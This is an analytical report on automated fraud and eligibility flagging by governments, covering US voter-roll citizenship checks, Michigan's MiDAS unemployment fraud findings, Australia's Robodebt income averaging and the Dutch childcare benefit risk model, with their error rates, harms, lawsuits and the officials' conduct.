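That same day, in a separate case in Washington, D.C., Judge Tanya Chutkan barred the Justice Department and Homeland Security from sending such lists to states or asking them to hold back ballots. She said the data might not be reliable, according to The Straits Times' *Judge blocks Trump administration from pressuring states over non-citizen voting*. On election day, however, the Ninth Circuit voted 6–5 to let federal officials make these requests and warn of prosecution, but did not require states to comply, according to UA.News' *The Trump Administration May Require States to Set Aside Suspicious Ballots* (2026).

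Researchers at UCLA's Voting Rights Project had meanwhile compared the list with California's current voter file. Salon (2026) reported that they could not match 8,880 of the 20,930 names (42%) and identified at least 22 people who appeared to be citizens. The first finding is stronger. Someone who isn't on the roll has no ballot to set aside, so the government was wrong to present all 20,930 people as registered voters. But a missing name doesn't show whether a person is a citizen. The researchers thought the number of citizens could be considerably higher than 22, but they had not established how much higher.

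Santa Cruz County found similar problems in its 81 names. More than half were not registered in the county, and some birth dates were in the future, including in 2044, according to *The Trump administration's voter roll crusade could continue* (Joffe-Block, 2026).

Three days after the election, the Justice Department dropped its lawsuit. It said California would have mixed the disputed ballots with the others before the next hearing, on November 13, leaving the court unable to order what the department wanted. The case ended without a ruling on the list's accuracy, according to The Rio Times' *US Drops Bid to Set Aside California Ballots* (2026). The hearing could have revealed how the government compiled the list, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s DOJ Ends California Suit Over Suspected Noncitizen Voters After Midterm Losses*.

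Federal prosecutors had subpoenaed several California counties for records of how they responded to the list, and Joffe-Block reports that the department did not withdraw the subpoenas when it withdrew the lawsuit. At least one local prosecutor, San Luis Obispo County District Attorney Dan Dow, is following up the names individually. He received 63 names and had charged one person by mid-November.

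### Who relied too much on the flags

State offices showed the clearest over-reliance on SAVE flags. Hoskins's office in Missouri ordered suspensions and Beecher's office in Alaska made voters inactive before checking individual cases. Nelson's office in Texas started a thirty-day process without checking records held by another state agency. Many local officials who received the lists of flagged voters distrusted them, and some recognized people on them.

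Local officials can make the same mistake, as those in Maricopa County did, and the Texas counties that only mailed notices did little to prevent it. Phillips is harder to classify. He canceled the registrations of people who didn't answer, but he doesn't seem to have trusted SAVE too much, since he thought his county's voter roll might be more accurate.

One reason state officials gave for acting was legal duty. Nelson's spokesperson, Alicia Pierce, said that using SAVE was part of the office's duty to ensure that only eligible citizens vote. In *Protecting What Matters Most*, published in The Missouri Times, Hoskins similarly called roll maintenance "voter protection". Election officials do have to keep ineligible people off the rolls, and some flags were correct. Polk County, Florida, confirmed that 69 flagged people were not citizens, but could not say how many others SAVE had flagged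 there or how many of them were citizens. In September, Texas referred 117 cases of possible non-citizen voting to its attorney general.

But a duty to maintain the roll doesn't justify suspending voters before checking their eligibility. North Carolina used the same federal system as Missouri and let flagged people keep voting while it looked into their cases.

Pierce's other explanation was that the Secretary of State's office isn't an investigative agency. This is partly persuasive, since the office didn't hold the license records and had to ask another agency for them. However, the office did ask in 2026 and received the data. If a state office with access to other agencies couldn't easily investigate, a small county was unlikely to do better.

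Each office also said someone else was responsible for the final decision. The federal agency said states decided what to do with SAVE's results, and Texas told its counties to investigate. Phillips said he was following the state's instructions. The law then required cancellation if the voter didn't answer, so a citizen could lose their registration without any official concluding they were a non-citizen.

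Ohio's secretary of state, Frank LaRose, argued that mistakes do little harm because voters can restore their registration immediately by showing proof of citizenship. Voters can do this only if they know about the cancellation and have the papers. A survey commissioned by the University of Maryland and the advocacy group VoteRiders found that 7% of adult citizens in Texas, and 12% of those under 30, don't have easy access to such documents. Nel, who was under 30, had to wait for a passport even though the federal government already had a record of his old one.

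## Michigan's automated unemployment fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let a computer system decide that people had committed fraud, fine them and start collecting the money. Many of the system's flags never reached an official, whereas election officials who received SAVE flags had to act on them, even if only by mailing a letter.

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, cost $47 million and replaced software about thirty years old. Around the same time, the agency laid off a third of its staff, including nearly everyone who investigated fraud, according to Gilman (2026) in *Code and Consequences*.

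### From a mismatch to a fraud finding

In December 2020, Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the process in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a lawsuit brought by five claimants. When an employer's wage records conflicted with a claimant's eligibility, MiDAS automatically sent the claimant a questionnaire. People who had chosen electronic notices had 10 days to answer, and everyone else had 14. Claimants who didn't answer in time were found to have knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. Texas canceled the registrations of voters who didn't reply, but it didn't conclude from this that they had lied.

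Answering the multiple-choice form didn't necessarily help, because certain choices led to a fraud finding even if the claimant also indicated that any false information was unintentional. MiDAS followed fixed rules supplied by the agency, called "logic trees", and had no way to determine what anyone had intended. A conflict between two wage records may show that the agency paid too much, but the cause could be a lie, a misread form or an employer's error.

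Sometimes the conflict wasn't real. When the agency had only an employer's quarterly total, it could spread the pay evenly across the weeks, a shortcut that Australia's Robodebt scheme also used. Someone who worked for half the quarter and then truthfully reported earning nothing would seem to have hidden wages. Khadija Cole's notice listed $733.45 for every week from April 5 to June 28, 2014. The agency demanded repayment of $4,706 in benefits and a penalty of $18,824.

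Cole's penalty was the maximum, four times the alleged overpayment, so the agency asked her for five times what it said it had overpaid. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. If they didn't appeal in time, MiDAS sent a demand for payment and then had their state and federal tax refunds intercepted. If that didn't cover the debt, the agency took money from their wages.

Many people learned of the fraud finding against them too late to appeal. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. The agency's questionnaire appeared in her online account the following May, and the fraud finding appeared a year after that. She admitted deleting the agency's emails and ignoring its online letters because she was no longer seeking benefits. Kristen Mendyk's notices went to an address she had left. The agency took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages, even though the post office had been returning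 some of the agency's letters.

Gilman writes that the agency never emailed people to tell them to check their accounts. Her source is a 2019 appeals ruling issued before the two sides exchanged evidence, when the judges had to accept the claimants' allegations as true. Lawson's later account shows that the agency did email Cahoo, who said the message was generic and gave no sign that it was important.

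### Advice and warnings

CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm that managed the project, had urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought doing so was too harsh on claimants. It suggested removing questionnaire answers that led to findings of no fraud, such as one about whether the overpayment was a mistake.

Under CSG's proposal, MiDAS would recommend a decision and an examiner would review it. An examiner who disagreed would need a manager's approval, so rejecting the computer's recommendation would take more work than accepting it. The agency automated the decision instead. It also ignored CSG's advice to tell claimants clearly that they had to complete the form.

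Stephen Geskey, the lawyer who ran the agency's policy group, testified that he had recommended against the logic trees for fraud and that his advice went "unheeded", according to the same district court's 2021 ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became director in 2014, said she had been unaware of any issues with the system. She had the automatic fraud findings switched off in August 2015, after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often.

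The next month, the US Department of Labor told Moffett-Massey that federal rules required a complete investigation before any fraud finding, and that an automated system could not make that finding. She replied that her staff had searched the regulations and found no such limit.

### How many findings were wrong

The agency later reviewed its findings in stages:

| Cases reviewed | Number | Reversed | Share |
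|---|---|---|---|
| First batch of fully automated findings, 2016 | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Findings with some staff involvement, by May 2017 | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |
| All fully automated findings without an appeal, August 2017 | 40,195 | about 34,000 | 85% |
| All findings referred to an investigator, without an appeal, August 2017 | 22,589 | about 10,000 | 44% |

The best-known error rate, 93%, comes from a review by the agency and the Department of Labor, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), though the 2019 appeals ruling credited it to the state's Auditor General. The figure covers fewer than half of the 53,633 cases then counted as flagged by MiDAS, so it isn't the error rate for the whole system.

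The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reversed about 70% of the 62,784 fraud findings it reviewed, according to the final figures in its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). If the 40,195 automated cases included the entire first batch, the agency reversed roughly three quarters of the remaining automated cases. This estimate is rough because the agency's case counts changed between announcements.

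The Auditor General did report a similar figure in February 2016, stating that only 8% of appeals had ended with the fraud finding upheld. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) presents this as a 92% error rate. But people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so that rate can't be applied to everyone MiDAS accused.

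Few people appealed. Appeals resolved 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, while the agency's review reversed about 44,000 findings that no one had appealed.

The agency said that in most of the cases it reversed, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. They might still have had to repay the benefits, though not the penalty. The agency also reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many employers were slow to do, so some of those claimants may have hidden earnings. Michigan's reversal rates could therefore be too high or too low as a measure of how many people were honest, whereas the error counts for voter lists are mostly minimums.

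### What staff involvement changed

In the final figures, the error rate was 85% for automated cases and 44% for cases involving staff. This doesn't establish that staff involvement reduced errors, because the agency didn't assign cases to the two groups at random. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) described the staff group as cases that had also involved contact with the claimant. Claimants whom an investigator had reached could explain what had happened. The automated group probably had more people who had never answered and were found to have committed fraud for that reason alone.

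Staff also weren't free to reach their own conclusions. Lawson found that employees who decided cases applied the same logic trees as the computer. In the case of Michelle Davison, one of the five claimants, employees' names appear beside nearly every step in the file. The agency sent a questionnaire to her old address, and the post office returned a later notice as undeliverable. She phoned with a new address in December 2014, but nobody sent the questionnaire again, and the agency found her guilty of fraud the following month. She appealed late and won in 2017.

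The agency's labels are also questionable. Its witness said an examiner had made the findings against Mendyk, but the file shows that the computer moved her cases through their final stages within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. If the agency labeled other cases the same way, some of the findings it counted as involving staff may have been automated in practice.

The interim review of staff cases gives the clearest explanation for the errors. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), 72% of the reversals were in cases where the agency had averaged quarterly wages, a method the Department of Labor had since disallowed. These reversals made up about a third of the staff cases reviewed by then, and an examiner who carefully followed the agency's policy would still have got them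 wrong.

In another 15% of reversals, the agency reached the claimant and obtained new information. In 7.5%, it already had relevant information that had arrived after the original decision. These cases suggest that reviewers could correct many errors by seeking more evidence. The figures are weak evidence of automation bias because they don't show how often staff deferred to the computer when they were free to disagree. They are much better evidence that having an employee handle a finding isn't enough to make it reliable.

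### What it cost claimants

The state's annual income from penalties rose from about $3 million to $69 million, according to Gilman. Some people lost homes to foreclosure, became homeless, or attempted suicide. Others struggled to find work because the fraud finding appeared in background checks. In 2017 the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people and said it was refunding $20.8 million, WKAR (2017) reported.

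Many people went bankrupt, but the number is uncertain. Gilman puts it at more than a thousand in one place and over 11,000 in another. Neither figure shows how many would have avoided bankruptcy without the fraud finding. The agency also made bankruptcy less useful by asking courts not to cancel debts from fraud findings. It made this request in Cahoo's bankruptcy in January 2017, about a month before she received a new decision in her fraud case. She had faced a penalty of $28,380 on $7,095 in benefits.

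Appealing could be expensive even for claimants who won. Michigan Public (2015) reported that a claimant named Patterson hired a lawyer with $2,000 he had set aside for taxes. The judge ruled for him because there was no evidence of fraud. Appeals were also slow, with a backlog that peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

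### The lawsuits

In December 2014 the agency accused Grant Bauserman of fraud and demanded $19,910. He followed the notices' instructions and appealed on time through the agency's website, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015, before it had resolved his case. That September it reviewed the information he had submitted, declared the findings "null and void" and returned his money.

Grant Bauserman and other claimants sued for damages, arguing that Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had taken their property without due process, meaning fair notice and a chance to be heard. The state answered that they already had remedies under unemployment law. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 for the claimants in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). Justice Cavanagh wrote that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their constitutional rights, unless the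 constitution leaves enforcement to another branch or that branch has provided an adequate remedy. Justice Viviano dissented, arguing that only the legislature could create such a right to damages.

That decision let the case continue without ruling on whether the claimants' allegations were true. The state then settled for $20 million, and a court approved the settlement in January 2024. It covered about 3,000 people, according to Carr (2024) in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. The total averages roughly $6,700 per person before any legal fees.

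The Cahoo case achieved much less. Lawson dismissed one claimant's case and refused to let the others represent a larger class. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals then ruled that the two remaining agency supervisors, Moffett-Massey and Geskey, were immune from suit. Officials are personally liable only if they break clearly established law. Earlier decisions had clearly required a hearing before the government cut off ongoing benefits, but these claimants had already stopped receiving theirs. The state had also sent them notices and given them a right to appeal before taking any money.

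The court did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional. It also gave little weight to whether people saw the notices, because that question was no longer part of the appeal. Two of the companies that worked on MiDAS settled in 2024 for a total of $180,000. They had argued that the agency alone was responsible because it had written the rules and they had only carried out its instructions.

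### Fraud flags since 2015

An earlier lawsuit, Zynda v. Arwood, did more to change how the agency worked. In a 2017 settlement, the state agreed to suspend collections based on the automated findings and to have people review future accusations. Michigan also passed a law forbidding fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

MiDAS stayed in use, and its flags could still hold up payments. Bridge Michigan (2021) reported that experts blamed the system for much of the delay in paying claims during the pandemic. In December 2023, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency was still planning to replace it (*UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed*, 2023).

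By then auditors were also complaining that the agency was too lenient. According to Michigan Capitol Confidential, they found that it had set penalties too low at least 49.4% of the time, partly because it had programmed the software incorrectly, and that it might have missed $840 million. These findings are compatible with the earlier reviews, since a system can accuse honest people and also undercharge people who committed fraud.

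In a case reported in March 2025, claimants alleged that Michigan was still improperly freezing benefits and demanding repayment, in breach of the 2017 settlement. Another case, on behalf of people who had to repay benefits before their appeals were resolved, led to a $55 million settlement that was awaiting final approval in April 2025.

Pressure to detect fraud has grown nationally, partly because the losses are large. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, estimated that thieves took $100 billion to $135 billion in unemployment benefits during the pandemic, or 11% to 15% of the total paid. More recently, criminals in Minnesota stole from food, housing and other aid programs. Gilman reports that the Trump administration cited the Minnesota thefts when it froze child care and welfare funds in other states that had no connection to them. She also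 writes that the administration's Department of Government Efficiency replaced federal workers with AI meant to detect fraud.

These figures measure stolen money, so they can't show how many people today's systems wrongly flag. Gilman attributes most of the recent fraud to organized groups, which often file claims under stolen identities. Wage checks like those MiDAS used are poorly suited to finding these claims, because the wage records may belong to a real worker who never filed.

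## Australia's Robodebt

Australia averaged people's wages much as Michigan did, but on a far larger scale and often over a whole year instead of a quarter. From 2015 to 2019, its Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through an agency called Centrelink, compared the income people had declared with what their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures seemed to conflict and the person couldn't explain why, the department sent them a debt notice. The scheme had several official names, but Australians know it as Robodebt.

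### Income averaging

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. An employer's report to the tax office may show only the total for the financial year. Income averaging divides that total equally among the fortnights.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other 13 on benefits, truthfully reporting no income. The employer reports A$26,000 for the year. That averages A$1,000 a fortnight across all 26, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing. The table assumes an invented benefit of A$500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

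| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Real income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | none | A$500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | none claimed | A$50 |
| Apparent overpayment | none | A$450 |

The person reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but the apparent debt over the 13 fortnights on benefits is A$5,850. Robodebt could add a 10% penalty, which would bring it to A$6,435.

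Both records in this example are correct and up to date, unlike the license records in Texas, but the tax figure covers too long a period. If the employer had reported that the job lasted only six months, averaging the income over those months would have produced no debt. But employers didn't have to give dates more exact than the financial year.

Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits don't. An expert who advised the later public inquiry explained in Austaxpolicy that students were especially exposed to errors because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. If a student graduates and starts a full-time job, averaging can make it look as if they earned those wages while still studying.

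### What the department stopped doing

The department had compared benefit and tax records for years before Robodebt, but it used a mismatch only as a reason to look at the file. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, described the old process in its report's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Each year, staff picked about 20,000 files that seemed most likely to involve an overpayment. An officer checked each file and contacted the claimant. If that didn't explain the difference, the officer required the employer to say what it had paid and when. Staff sometimes averaged income, but only in limited circumstances and often after the claimant had agreed that the result matched their real income.

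Under Robodebt, the department no longer had to ask the employer. It treated the tax figure as correct unless the claimant disproved it. The original plan covered 866,857 mismatches from three financial years and was supposed to provide most of the A$1.7 billion in savings expected from a wider package of measures. A mismatch isn't necessarily an overpayment, and the department had already reviewed the most suspicious files from those years, which had probably yielded most of the recoverable money. Officials still seem to have assumed that hundreds of thousands of old mismatches meant a large amount of uncollected debt.

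After the online system launched fully in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week. It had previously reviewed that many files in a year.

Claimants now had to show what they had earned in particular fortnights up to five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had since gone out of business. The staff who designed the letters left out the compliance division's telephone number so that people would have to respond online. Many letters went to old addresses. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have expected to charge most people without hearing from them.

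Answering could also lead to a debt. Some people logged in and correctly confirmed their employer's name and their total earnings. The system then averaged the total and charged them without prior warning. Moynihan's *Robodebt* describes another trap, a long page of legal text on which clicking "Next" at the bottom counted as admitting the overpayment.

By January 27, 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system. Averaging was how the system normally worked, though officials later defended it as a last resort for people who had not supplied better information.

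### How much the government withdrew

In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised the government that it was bound to lose part of a class action over the debts. The government then announced that it would cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging and refund what people had paid. According to the Royal Commission, the government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of roughly A$1,960 each, and wrote off debts totaling A$1.751 billion.

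The A$1.751 billion appears to include the refunds. Adding both later class action settlements to it gives about A$2.4 billion, which matches the total cost reported in The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

The government withdrew all of the debts that relied on averaging because averaging could not prove that a debt existed. It did not work out what each person owed, so the withdrawals do not show that every flag was wrong. Some people had been overpaid, since irregular earnings are easy to misreport when they must be declared every fortnight. No one knows how many, or whether their debts were large enough to be worth collecting.

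Refunds came too late to undo much of the harm. Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, had A$11,500 taken from her bank account without warning in 2017, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026). The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

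### What officials knew

In late 2014, before the scheme began, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, consulted its own lawyers about averaging. They advised that it might not comply with the law, which based benefits on actual fortnightly income. A separate policy opinion contained a warning that debts calculated by averaging might be wrong.

In February 2015 Human Services told ministers that the plan would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, agreed that the two departments should develop the plan and consider the necessary legislation. By March 3 the version for Cabinet said that no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. Because the number of reviews was still 866,857 and the expected savings had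 barely fallen, the Royal Commission found it "not credible" that anyone closely involved believed averaging had been dropped.

Compliance officers in Human Services reported problems in person and in writing in early 2016, before most of the notices went out. Moynihan writes that the department's leaders dismissed their criticism. By January 2017 the news media were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts, and the department paused the online system to improve it.

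The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, was by then examining the scheme. Social Services gave him a new opinion in which one of its own lawyers approved averaging "as a last resort" but cited no law or court decision. When he asked about earlier advice, senior officials handed over the 2014 opinion. They said Human Services had since changed the plan to let people correct the tax figures, although people could already do that under the original plan.

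In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system produced accurate debts based on the information available to it. This was a poor test of accuracy because the system often had only a yearly income total. Ministers still cited the report for the next two years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

Several members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed benefit decisions, set debts aside because income averaging alone could not prove them. Human Services disagreed with these rulings, so it should have referred them to Social Services to consider an appeal, which could have settled the question for everyone. Instead it obtained other evidence to correct each of those debts, as the tribunal had directed, and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, so other claimants had little chance of learning that the argument against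 averaging had succeeded.

In August 2018, the law firm Clayton Utz advised that the government could not use averages to decide what a person was entitled to. Officials left the advice in draft and did not act on it. When a claimant named Masterton went to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero in the hope of ending the case, much as it had done with the tribunal. It also agreed to consult the Solicitor-General, who advised in September that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without other evidence of steady earnings. In November the government settled a second case, brought by a claimant named Amato, and stopped raising debts on averages alone.

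### Automation bias or a policy choice

Parts of Robodebt resemble automation bias. Officials inferred debts from mismatches without examining individual cases. Later internal legal advice appears to have assumed that if averaging produced a debt, the claimant must have failed to report income. This was circular, because the averaging was the only evidence of unreported income. The Ombudsman's review of the system's rules also gave too much weight to whether the calculation followed them.

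In his *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026), Morrison says that averaging was a longstanding practice. An official who had seen it used for years might reasonably have thought that Robodebt merely automated it. This is partly right. Staff did use averages before 2015, but they had usually tried to find the real figures first, and Robodebt removed that step.

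The evidence for a deliberate policy is stronger. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of the scheme. Staff also relied on the tax data to raise a debt when a person didn't respond, so the main error did not depend on a computer making the decision. The Cabinet proposal also omitted averaging, which is even harder to explain as misplaced trust in a machine, because officials who thought averaging was sound and lawful would have had little reason to hide it.

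The government relied on automation partly to save money. Its forecast savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, and Moynihan notes that it judged the scheme by gross savings instead of accuracy. Many of the staff who dealt with claimants did not trust the results, and one caseworker described working in "an unfair system of oppression".

Robodebt was therefore mainly a policy choice. Automation allowed the government to apply the policy to hundreds of thousands of people before the courts stopped it.

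### Findings against officials

The Royal Commission referred six people, including Morrison, to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). In June 2024 the NACC declined to investigate, saying it was unlikely to find significant new evidence, according to The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*. By then a separate Public Service Commission inquiry had found that four serving and three former public servants had breached their obligations.

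The NACC opened an investigation in April 2025. Its report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), published the following March, found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

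The NACC cleared Morrison and the other three of corruption, but this was not a finding that they handled the scheme well. It investigated only particular events and considered only whether each person's conduct was corrupt. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. It had reached its findings on the balance of probabilities, and a criminal court could not have used some of their most important admissions.

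### The second settlement

In June 2021, the Federal Court approved a settlement of A$112 million in the first class action. The settlement included legal costs and paid interest to some claimants, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence that officials may have known the scheme was unlawful, or been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Such evidence could support a claim for misfeasance in public office, which is a deliberate or reckless abuse of official power. The claimants' lawyers appealed the first settlement in September 2024, and a year later the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. Other amounts brought the total to A$548.5 million, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025).

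Justice Beach approved the settlement on June 23, 2026, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, and called the scheme a "fiasco in public administration". About 125,000 people had registered for a share, which works out at an average of A$3,800 each. The government later planned a law to exempt the payments from tax and from the income tests for benefits, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

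People had to register by a deadline to be paid, and the government notified them by mail, email, text message or online inbox. The number who registered was about a third of the 381,000 people who had received refunds, though the two groups may not match exactly and some people may have chosen not to claim. But such notices had already failed to reach many people about their alleged debts, so they were an unreliable way to tell people about the payments.

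### Rules for automated decisions

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Agencies would have to tell people in plain language when they use automation, give them a clear way to seek a review, and publish the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. The Commission also suggested a body to monitor and audit these systems.

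Publishing the rules would have helped claimants and their lawyers, because Robodebt's notices didn't explain how a debt had been calculated. It would have had less effect on officials who already knew the rules. To address officials' conduct, the Royal Commission recommended that any new spending proposal state whether it needs a change in the law and include the relevant legal advice. It also recommended a legal duty to help the Ombudsman with investigations, and publication of important first-level rulings on benefits.

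The Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) reported in 2026 that the changes to budget proposals and to dealings with the Ombudsman were in place. The recommendations on automated decisions were weaker, since they were only to "consider" a new legal framework and an audit body. In *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (March 2026), Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, was still calling for stronger regulation of automated decisions.

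## Dutch childcare benefits and municipal welfare risk scores

Every month from April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a statistical model to score applications for childcare benefit by how much they resembled earlier applications that had turned out to be wrong. It sent the highest-scoring ones to officials. Unlike this model, MiDAS and Robodebt applied fixed rules to wage records, so a claimant's lawyer could at least look for the rule that had produced a debt.

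The model became one of the best-known parts of a scandal in which the authority treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, often over small mistakes. But it probably never selected most of the people the government later recognized as victims.

### How the model chose applications

The Dutch state pays part of working parents' childcare costs in advance, calculates the right amount later and asks for any excess back. By 2013 the government was under pressure to catch bad claims sooner, because a criminal group had registered Bulgarians at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

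The new "risk classification model" estimated the chance that an application, or a change to one, contained an error, fraudulent or not. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes how it worked. Staff trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications, and kept adding new ones. The resulting scorecard gave points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and the childcare center. These points determined each application's risk score, which ranged from 0 to 1. The tax authority said officials checked nearly every application above 0.8, along with the highest-scoring ones below it.

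The tax authority confirmed to the regulator in writing that the official who received a case couldn't see which indicators had raised its score. Knowing only that a case had a high risk score might encourage an official to keep looking until they found a fault. Researchers later ran an experiment on whether Dutch civil servants defer to algorithms.

The government published the outcomes for 2014 to 2019 in *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*. They include outcomes for rent benefit, for which the tax authority used the same kind of model.

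| Result of the official's check | Childcare benefit | Rent benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | 1,813 (7%) | 4,115 (6%) |
| Unchanged | 7,866 (30%) | 17,380 (26%) |
| Lowered | 6,155 (24%) | 19,186 (29%) |
| Stopped | 10,181 (39%) | 26,069 (39%) |
| All cases selected | 26,054 | 66,828 |

Officials left the benefit alone or raised it in 37% of the childcare cases, so they weren't simply approving the model's suggestions. But not all of the other 63% were correct flags. Officials asked for evidence by letter in 18,306 childcare cases and received none in 7,946 (43%). They stopped the benefit in 6,699 cases after sending a letter but no reminder. As with the Texas notices, a parent who didn't reply may still have been entitled to the money.

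### How nationality entered

One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The model didn't distinguish between other nationalities, and it counted a Dutch citizen with a second passport as Dutch. The head of the benefits office told the regulator that not being Dutch raised the risk score, though never enough to produce a high score by itself.

The tax authority said it had used this indicator since 2013, but the regulator could confirm its use only from March 2016 because nobody had documented the model's earlier training. The indicator was dropped from the model in October 2018, when retraining showed that it no longer helped predict errors. It therefore seems to have been removed for statistical reasons, not because anyone had decided it was unfair.

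The government told Amnesty International, for its report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), that asking whether someone was Dutch did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty rightly rejected this, since two otherwise identical applicants could get different scores if only one of them was Dutch.

The regulator found that the Tax Authority had unlawfully kept data on people's second nationalities, but that the model had never used it. News reports often say that the authority penalized dual nationality. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that the authority still held this data for 1.4 million people in May 2018, although it should have removed it in 2014.

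Removing the citizenship indicator would not have made the selections neutral, because other indicators were also connected with migration or poverty. The government's 2022 analysis found that an indicator based on the applicant's citizen service number had a discriminatory effect. People born in the Netherlands normally get this number at birth and immigrants get it later, which probably explains the effect. Of the people selected for childcare checks, 23% had a partner, compared with 86% of all applicants, according to *Overzicht van de analyse op de uitkomsten van het risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*.

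Equinet, a network of European equality bodies, lists odds ratios for applicants of foreign descent. A ratio of 1 would mean that they had the same odds of selection as everyone else.

| Method of selection | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk classification model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| High benefit amount | 5.60 | 3.52 |
| Group fraud investigations | 16.10 | not available |

The second method picked people because they received a lot of money, on the assumption that large claims were more likely to contain errors. It needed no machine learning, but it also fell much more heavily on people of foreign descent. The gap was widest in the group investigations, where officials chose the targets themselves.

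### Group investigations and all-or-nothing repayment

In 2013 the tax authority also set up a team to find organized fraud, particularly through childcare providers. The team and the benefits office sometimes used nationality to decide whom to investigate. For example, after a warning about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants who had it, according to Amnesty International. Even if everyone named in the warning had been guilty, nationality would have been the only reason for investigating the other 98%.

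Once officials had selected parents by either route, the authority could demand the entire benefit back for as little as a missing signature on the childcare contract, or a late or incomplete payment of the parents' own share.

The state paid up to 96% of childcare costs for the poorest families. If care cost €15,000 a year, the state would pay €14,400 and the parent €600. If she paid only €500, the real cost was €14,900 and the state should have covered €14,304. She had received €96 too much, but under the all-or-nothing rule she had to repay the full €14,400. A high-income parent, for whom the state paid a third of the cost, would owe about €5,000 for the same shortfall. The rule therefore hit poor families hardest, however their claims had come to an official's attention.

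If someone the office had labeled a fraudster owed more than €3,000, it also automatically recorded "intent or gross negligence" against them, and they could then no longer repay in installments. Of the 20,022 people the model had selected for childcare checks, 2,023 (about one in ten) later had this label on their record.

Amnesty also says that the fraud teams had to recover enough money to cover their own costs, which gave them a reason to pursue large debts, and that parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. Some parents lost their homes or jobs, and some marriages broke down.

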